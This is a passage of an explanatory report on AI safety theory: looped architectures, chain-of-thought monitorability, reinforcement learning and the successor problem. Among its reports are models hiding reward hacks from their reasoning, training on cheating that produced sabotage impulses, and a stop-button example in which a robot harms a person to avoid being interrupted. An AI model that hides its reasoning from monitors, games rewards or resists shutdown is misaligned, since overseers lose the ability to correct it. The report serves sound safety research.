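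Some architectural changes reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their automatic calculator to compare Gemma 3 with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small networks. The mixture-of-experts model used 11 billion parameters per token and had a calculated depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A developer can run the calculator before training because it needs only the architecture.

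### Deciding what counts as readable

How much of a looped model's reasoning is hidden depends heavily on which steps we accept as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes by revising many tokens at once over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its unreadable computation is 28.6 times as deep as that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times as deep if they can.

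Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for deciding, before training, whether an output counts as readable. It does if the model learned to produce it from human-readable material in pretraining, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output to it or changed the model to treat it as another kind of data. Ordinary post-training doesn't change the classification, so a chain of thought that has become garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable.

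That choice makes the measure easy to apply, but a low depth only means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens. A developer still has to test on the trained model whether people can understand those tokens.

### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, but lets the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

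Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report, quotes other reactions. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

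OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of OpenAI's research. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Pachocki and Greenblatt had agreed about the danger in a 2025 paper they co-wrote with Korbak and others, which listed new architectures among the threats to monitoring. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to report such changes.

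If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the bottom rows of the table. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to a million layer steps in a row, whereas one pass through the looped model in our example performs 200. For a task that needs around a million consecutive steps, both models have to write down most of their intermediate results.

But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and may be the wrong baseline. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. If GPT-4 had 100 layers and Astra's immediate predecessor had 70, for example, a depth of 200 would be within Pachocki's limit but almost three times the predecessor's. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth equals years of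 growth at the usual pace.

OpenAI's tests found Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, though the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. To isolate the effect of looping, someone would have to train a version of Astra without loops on the same data and compare the two.

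Looping would leave much other transformer theory intact. The equations for attention heads still apply on every round, although a head's function might change between rounds. The persona selection model doesn't depend on the number of layers. By the definition used in this report, looping is therefore a paradigm shift only for theories that need a tight limit on depth, and its effect on those theories depends on the number of loops. Four loops weaken the monitoring argument by moving some tasks below the limit, while thousands could make its first premise false for almost any task of practical interest.

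### Erosion without a new architecture

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, introduced 13 evaluations across 24 environments to measure monitorability directly, and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe its three types of test. In the first, a monitor has to tell from the chain of thought whether researchers changed the prompt. In the second, it has to identify which steps the model used to reach a correct answer, and in the third, it has to predict some property of the response.

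In November 2026, a further OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), examined what makes monitoring harder, looking at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. Rather than measuring monitorability directly, it used two proxies, which were how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like (controllability).

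Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without text, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. The conclusion is significant coming from OpenAI, which treats monitorability as central to its safety cases and has relied on the chain of thought to provide it.

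In an earlier test, in March 2026, OpenAI measured how well 13 reasoning models could control their chains of thought when instructed to. Each model's score was the share of its chains of thought that followed the instructions, and the scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. OpenAI took the low scores as a good sign, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it.

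Both proxies are imperfect, as the November study acknowledges. They measure whether a model could do without readable reasoning, not whether it will. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can follow instructions about its reasoning may have no motive to hide anything.

The finding about pretraining matters most here because it doesn't depend on looping. Developers judge a pretrained model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

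$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 5, 2026), draganover collected evidence that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning can do more without a chain of thought afterwards, and argued that looping, as reported in Astra, can add to this effect.

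A correlation across models doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, because models that predict text better usually also differ in size and training data, and may have more layers. There is still reason to expect a connection. Depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can perform in one pass, but a model may use those steps inefficiently. Sheffield and colleagues mention a method that trains a model to do several written reasoning steps in one pass without adding depth. Better pretraining could have a similar effect by teaching the model more facts and shortcuts.

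If this explanation is correct, keeping the standard transformer would only slow the weakening of the safety argument. The model's depth would still be limited, but fewer and fewer dangerous tasks would need more than one pass. The same problem would affect any architecture pretrained to predict text, because the purpose of that training is to lower perplexity. Developers would find it much harder to give up better predictions than to leave out loops.

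### Training for monitorability

There is also evidence that developers can push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a chain of thought $C$ and an output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{c,\,y} p(c,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

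Suppose a model gives one of two answers equally often. The mutual information between its reasoning and its answer is 1 bit if the reasoning always reveals the answer, and 0 if the reasoning reads the same either way. Calculating the reward requires neither labelled examples nor a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular monitor.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three test models with reasoning that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, each in a different way. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such changes, the extra training helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses, and the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer.

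These results show that a decline in monitorability need not be permanent. But they don't restore the original argument, because the training makes a model more likely to write informative reasoning but doesn't make that reasoning necessary. With a shallow transformer, a developer could point to a limit that holds however the model was trained. After monitorability training, the developer has to show that the model still writes informative reasoning in situations nobody tested, and has to show this again for the next model.

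Mutual information between reasoning and output is also an incomplete target. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that some is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The text may contain information that a monitor can't extract, or the monitor may make poor use of what it extracts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes improves monitorability without any special reward for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines reports of this gain early in training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It finds that the gain does not always occur and depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following.

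Training on a model's reasoning can backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run that put training pressure directly on the chain of thought. The model's reasoning didn't mention some of its reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly), and the share it left out more than tripled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

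## Does theory built on pretrained models survive heavy reinforcement learning?

Changing how developers train a transformer can make much of the theory of language models inapplicable to it, even if its architecture stays the same. The most vulnerable theories explain an assistant's behaviour by what the network learned from human text. They assume that pretraining determines most of that behaviour and that post-training only adjusts it. Reinforcement learning rewards results whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote, so enough of it could make that assumption false.

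### Simulators and characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a pretrained language model as a simulator of the people in its texts. A network that can continue both a nurse's diary and a con artist's letters need not share the aims of either. The theory depends on the training objective, so it should cover any architecture that learns by prediction. The blog Astral Codex Ten credits another writer, Nostalgebraist, with extending the idea to chatbots. In this view, ChatGPT is still a simulator, but it now simulates one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant".

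The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues uses this idea to predict the effects of training. For each training example, we ask what sort of character would respond that way, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. Their evidence includes the finding that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically still work after post-training. They also cite a study that found a direction in activation space that separates assistant-like characters from others and already existed in the base models.

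Marks and colleagues expect pretraining to dominate, partly because post-training may teach little that is new and partly because a network can easily fit the post-training data by reusing a character it has already learned. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the characters. The "router" view falls between these two and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for picking characters. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, such a mechanism could switch to whichever character held a user's attention, so the system would pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it.

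Current models give some evidence against the shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the text with metadata from a programming notebook, much as a base model might. A network with its own goals would have less reason to revert to plain text prediction. But this evidence comes from models that had a great deal of pretraining before their post-training, and Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give other kinds of agency more opportunity to develop.

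### When reward outweighs the pretrained model

A standard formula gives an idea of how much reinforcement learning it takes. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives response $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that response. Developers often want a new model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the old one, so they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

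The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

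Suppose the pretrained model gives a response with reward 1 only 1% of the time, and a response with reward 0 the other 99%. The optimum then depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of the rewarded response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The odds between any two responses $a$ and $b$ follow a simple rule:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

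Reward outweighs pretraining once the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the natural logarithm of the odds against the response. This threshold is 4.6 for a response with a 1% chance and 13.8 for one with a one-in-a-million chance. Each tendency has its own threshold, so there is no single point at which pretraining stops mattering in general.

The rule also helps persona theories. If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the pretrained model, however small $\beta$ is. For example, if the reward depends only on whether an answer to a math problem is right, the optimal model's right answers would be as polite or rude as the pretrained model's right answers. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Marks and colleagues discuss the similar view that fine-tuning amounts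 to conditioning a predictive model on new evidence, but they think it is somewhat too strong for the data.

Real training differs from the formula in at least two ways. First, a developer can reward only responses that the model produces. A response with a 1% chance turns up at least once in 16 samples about 15% of the time, but a one-in-a-million response has only a 1.6% chance of turning up even in 16,000 samples. Training may never reward such a response, whatever the formula implies. Second, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding one behaviour can change unrewarded ones.

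Many developers now omit the penalty. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) does so, following other recent work. With $\beta = 0$, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. But training still starts from the pretrained model, takes small steps and stops at some point, so the pretrained tendencies can persist. We would have to measure how much of them remains.

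### Counting changed weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model with over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 86.0% of the model's weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

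These figures depend on rounding, so they may not show that post-training adds little. Developers commonly store weights in BF16, a format with so few digits that a weight must change by about 1/256 of its size before the stored value moves. Miahi and Belilovsky used a typical step size of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, at which a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. They found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept their stored values.

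In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap directly in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each step changed only about 0.6% of the BF16 weights, but more than 99% of the weights in the more precise copy that the training algorithm keeps.

Rounding is only part of the explanation, since it affects supervised fine-tuning too. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning changes the principal weights, which carry much of the structure that pretraining created, less often than chance would predict. Low precision, it argues, merely makes this bias visible. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed one model through training and found that the share of changed weights grew, so heavier training might leave fewer weights untouched.

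The share of changed weights is a weak guide to behaviour. The 70-billion-parameter model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined kept 95.2% of its weights, but more than 3 billion changed. The changes affected nearly all of the weight matrices and spanned many directions within them.

### New abilities or better odds?

A more direct test is whether the trained model can do anything the base model can't. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 1\%$ and 256 attempts, that is 92%. A base model that usually fails on a single attempt may therefore already have the ability, and reinforcement learning may only make the model use it reliably.

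According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often improved results only when the model had few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the base model frequently did better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts. Longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

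Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places where training changes a model's behavior. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on math and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition. Its success rate on one attempt rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of it.

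Although the substitutions were few, each one shapes everything the base model writes afterwards, and the average response nearly doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Still, the small number of substitutions suggests that the base model could already carry out most of the reasoning once something steered it at the right moments. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

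Other experiments found something closer to new abilities, mostly in combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems into pairs in which the second required the answer to the first, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.39%, compared with 40.27% after the same kind of training on single problems. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning created new combinations when the model already had the component skills, and otherwise only amplified what the model could already do.

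Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first learned from examples to solve two-part problems, and reinforcement learning then extended this to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had each of the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training raised one model's score on polygon rotation by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but scores on problems requiring a new kind of strategy mostly stayed near zero.

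*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models from three families improved on pass@256 as well as on single attempts. Its method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability and has a teacher guide the model on them, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned. The new reasoning therefore came partly from the teacher, which is closer to imitation than to discovery by trial and error.

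These studies suggest that a model's starting point matters a great deal but does not set a fixed limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews the debate and takes a similar view, that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Most of the experiments used small models and much shorter training runs than those of leading companies. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence on both sides. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch.

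New abilities threaten persona theories less than new motives do. An assistant could learn a proof technique that no human has used and still behave like the same character in every other way.

### What a model learns from rewarded cheating

Reward hacking tests the motives more directly. When hacks earn a reward, the formula predicts more of them on that task but doesn't predict what happens elsewhere.

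Persona selection predicts that training a model to cheat on coding tasks will lead to wider misbehaviour, as it does for training on insecure code. According to persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a third-party summary, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced impulses towards sabotage and a desire for world domination. The summary doesn't give how often this happened.

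The best evidence for the persona explanation comes from experiments with "inoculation prompting", in which researchers train a model on the same insecure code as before but have the user ask for insecure code. This largely prevents the model from becoming broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues, who describe the experiments, compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting and not bullying. If training on insecure code had directly installed a wish to do harm, the wording of the request should have mattered much less.

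A theory of pretrained characters therefore explains some of the damage that bad rewards can do, and has already given developers a countermeasure, inoculation prompting. But inoculation prompting works only because the network learned from human text which traits go together, so it wouldn't work on a network trained from random weights without that text.

Marks and colleagues found no decline in how well their theory predicted behaviour during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training. This evidence is encouraging but informal, and they consider it plausible that the theory will become much less useful. They suspect the risk is greatest when an AI has no human character to imitate, for example if it learns to operate hundreds of factories at once from industrial sensor readings.

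### Byrnes's brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a larger change. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be a "brain-like" reinforcement learner, and that the good behaviour of today's language models is little evidence of how it will behave. He describes a system with a model of the world that predicts the result of each action, a "critic" that estimates how good that result would be, and an "actor" that chooses actions the critic rates highly.

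A system choosing actions at random would never found a company or invent a science, so something has to explain how a system that can do these things finds the rare actions that work. He thinks only two explanations hold up in practice: imitation, where the system does what a skilled human would have done, and consequentialism, where it searches for actions that bring about a result. Imitators inherit human decency along with human skill, but a search for results doesn't inherit that decency and tends to find whatever works, including deception.

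He attributes most of a language model's ability to imitation. In a February 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he pointed out that reinforcement learning yields about one bit of reward per attempt at a problem, whereas pretraining provides information at every token. A pass-or-fail reward for an 8,192-token answer carries at most 1 bit, while a human text of that length would carry 8,192 bits even if each token held only one bit of surprise. He also cited a finding that a base model can usually match the trained model's first answer within a thousand tries. Raising a response's probability from one in a thousand to near certainty takes only about ten bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$).

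Byrnes believes that imitation will not be enough because powerful AI needs continual learning, in which it keeps updating its weights as it gains knowledge. He imagines millions of AI systems sealed in a data centre for centuries with no new human data. Humans invented language, science and industry without outside help. For AI systems to do the same, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. If they kept whatever led to good results, they would be learning from consequences, and the influence of pretraining would gradually fade.

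A penalty that looks strong in any single round gives no lasting protection if the reference model keeps changing. Suppose developers train with $\beta = 1$ and then repeat the training, each time using the latest model as the new $\pi_0$. By the formula, the log-odds of the rewarded response rise by 1 every round. The response that began at 1% reaches 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten.

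But repetition erodes only the tendencies that reduce the system's reward. If kindness and cruelty earned exactly the same reward, their odds would never change. Byrnes's conclusion therefore also requires that ruthlessness earns at least slightly more reward than kindness. He has a plausible reason to expect this. A developer can penalize only the lies that somebody detects, so the system learns that getting caught is bad.

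This is why Byrnes considers the design of the reward function central. Developers can give a system that learns from human text better characters to imitate, but a system that learns entirely from consequences has no such characters, so any good behavior has to come from its reward function. Byrnes takes people as proof that the problem can be solved, since he thinks that human brains also run on reinforcement learning and planning but that most people aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts built into the brain's reward function, and much of his research is about how they work.

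### Could imitation stay in the mix?

Byrnes expects language models to fall short of superintelligence. He adds that if someone does get them there, it will be by making them draw on consequentialism, which would lead to the same result he warns about. Progress in language models is therefore evidence against his forecast of a new paradigm, but not against his warning.

A better reply is that a system can become more consequentialist and still keep human-like goals, because it started from human imitation. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that people are themselves consequentialists with social instincts, and that an AI could learn to imitate how people discover things as well as what they already know. Byrnes answered that language models imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over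 to an entirely new subject. His answer depends on a claim about how language models generalize, which researchers could test by training models on long records of people learning.

Another reply is that almost any learning method can be combined with imitation. Early versions of a brain-like system would probably be inefficient, so developers would have a strong commercial reason to start them on human data or attach them to a language model. They would care more about getting a working system sooner than about whether the mixture was elegant. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeats what she hears understands less than one who stops to ask whether it makes sense. But language models learn from billions of lines of other people's code and get better at writing new code, so imitation need not be that shallow.

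In a mixed system, it would still be unclear which part has control. Liron said that people in debates often hope a friendly language model will stay in charge and reject the harmful plans that a more powerful planner proposes. He objected that other people could copy the planner without its friendly supervisor, and that the supervisor might not understand the plans well enough to judge them. Byrnes is more pessimistic and expects no friendly supervisor to survive enough learning from consequences.

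Experiments on the character of language models would then apply to the component that learned from text, and to the whole system as long as that component determined what the system did. If the planner's own learning determined this instead, the experiments could give false reassurance, because the system might still talk like a kindly assistant. A developer would have to compare what the system says with the plans it selects, and check whether they still agree after months of learning.

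### Does more reinforcement learning produce an idealized agent?

If theories of imitation apply less well after heavy reinforcement learning, agent theory might seem to be the natural replacement, and the formula gives some support for this. With $\beta = 0$, the optimal model always gives a response with the highest reward, as an expected-utility maximizer would if its utility were the reward. With a large $\beta$, the optimum stays close to the simulator, and lowering $\beta$ moves it towards the idealized agent.

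Agent theory's best-known warning is about instrumental goals, which help achieve almost any other goal. Liron recalled a demonstration by Jaan Tallinn in which a simulated robot pushes boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button. Suppose finishing earns 10 points and the person has a 20% chance of pressing the button. Leaving the person alone earns 8 points on average. If running the person over loses 1 point because of the delay but guarantees that the robot finishes, it earns 9. A search for the highest score therefore picks running the person over, without any hostility towards people. The same reasoning applies to nearly any task that someone could interrupt.

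The example assumes that the system searches over plans and scores them by points. A trained network need not do either, because reward need not become its goal. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces the behaviour that came before it. It is not an input to the network, which may never represent it at all. Imagine a robot that learns in mazes whose exits are always green. It could learn to look for exits, to look for green things or just to follow a set of habits that work in those mazes. All three earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't tell us which one the robot learned. In a maze with a green wall and a red exit, they would come apart.

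This objection shows that training a system on reward doesn't imply that it wants reward, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. A robot that looks for green things also has a goal, and can have the same instrumental reasons to keep a person from stopping it. A system that runs on a bundle of habits is less worrying, but only while those habits are enough for its tasks. The longer and more novel the tasks that developers reward, the fewer of them habits will cover, and the more useful it will be to plan towards an outcome. This is a reason to expect agent theory to become more applicable with heavier reinforcement learning, as a loose guide to what capable planners tend to do. It is a weaker reason to expect preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

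How directly agent theory applies also depends on the system's design. In Byrnes's brain-like learner, the critic rates predicted outcomes and the system acts on the ratings, so part of the machine resembles the calculation that agent theory describes. A language model trained heavily on rewards has no such labelled part. Its planning, if any, could be spread across its weights or belong to a character it simulates. Even in the brain-like design, the critic learns its ratings from experience, and they can differ from the reward function that the developers wrote. Applying agent theory to it would therefore require finding out how the critic actually rates outcomes, including in situations that never came up in training.

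## What carries over when AI systems design their successors?

A transformer that designs a successor (a system that another AI designed or trained) doesn't have to build another transformer. It could write a program that searches by hand-coded rules, or train a network with the brain's learning rule instead of gradient descent. Even the broadest theory of neural networks would not apply to the hand-coded program. A change of designer is the hardest shift for any specific theory to survive, because it can remove several assumptions at once.

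AI systems may favour unfamiliar designs for economic reasons. Today's models suit developers who have a lot of computing power and relatively few skilled engineers. A transformer repeats the same kind of block dozens of times and one algorithm trains all of it, so a modest team can maintain it. If AI labour became cheap compared with chips, it might be worth building systems from millions of separately tuned parts, which no human team could maintain. This is speculative. Simple designs that make good use of more computation have often beaten handcrafted ones, and AI designers that learned from human research will probably start from human designs, as the DeepMind paper predicts.

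Human aims would also have to survive more than one handover, first from people to transformers as the most capable thinkers, and then from transformers to whatever they build. A technique that aligns transformers perfectly would preserve those aims only through the first handover, unless the transformers could align a different kind of system equally well.

### How much AI research AI systems already do

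OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

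Success rates are more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18 and from Anthropic:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' success on delegated tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| The same for tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
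| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

OpenAI's researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in an assessment published on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year's worth of progress takes a little over six months. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

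The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Very little of what the agents wrote in August was high-level planning. The researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for pretraining the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra.

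AI systems now carry out much of the work of AI development and are beginning to contribute to design. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to self-improving AI that stays aligned. In September, its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

Agent theory addressed this shift long before anyone could measure it. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might build a generally intelligent system that would then create a superintelligence, in which case the outcome would depend on how well the first system reasoned about the second. They called this reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, who emphasized how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of smarter minds.

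A parent system can't work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation. The paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that a system that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to approve the design for more abstract reasons.

In narrow cases, people have had good reason to trust a system whose actions they could not predict. *Vingean reflection*, an explanatory article, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be effective at it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the stronger we think a chess program is, the surer we are that it will win and the less sure we are of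 which moves it will play.

Deep Blue's programmers had the advantages of writing its search themselves and working on a game with an exact definition of winning. A language model that trains a neural network as its successor would not write the network's decision procedure itself, and nobody has an exact definition of acting well towards people.

The theorists looked for something as reliable as proof because small risks add up. If each new version has a 99.9% chance of keeping its predecessor's aims, and any loss is permanent, the chance that the aims survive 1,000 versions is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Some researchers replied that a system could accept its successor without proof, on any good evidence, including past experience, as engineers do when they approve most software. But the evidence would come from systems weaker than the successor, and the smarter the successor is, the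 less we can learn about it from its predecessors' record.

### The Löbian obstacle

Formal proof has a difficulty of its own. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system $T$ that includes arithmetic, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$" and $S(b)$ for "action $b$ is safe". The agent reasons as follows:

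1. The successor's code guarantees that it will take an action $b$ only if $\Box S(b)$.
2. The agent can't predict which actions the successor will take, so it needs an argument that covers all of them.
3. The successor's proofs must therefore be trustworthy in general, so the agent needs $\Box S(b) \rightarrow S(b)$ for every $b$.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the last step, even though the agent already relies on $T$ for its own decisions. The theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. So $T$ can prove that a statement's provability in $T$ implies the statement only if $T$ already proves the statement.

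The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct $L$ so that $T$ proves it equivalent to $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$, or "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then:

1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$, because the two are equivalent. It can check its own proof of $L$ too, so it proves $\Box L$. Together these give a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
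2. Combining this with the assumption, $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
3. But that is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$, and therefore also $\Box L$.
4. From steps 2 and 3, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

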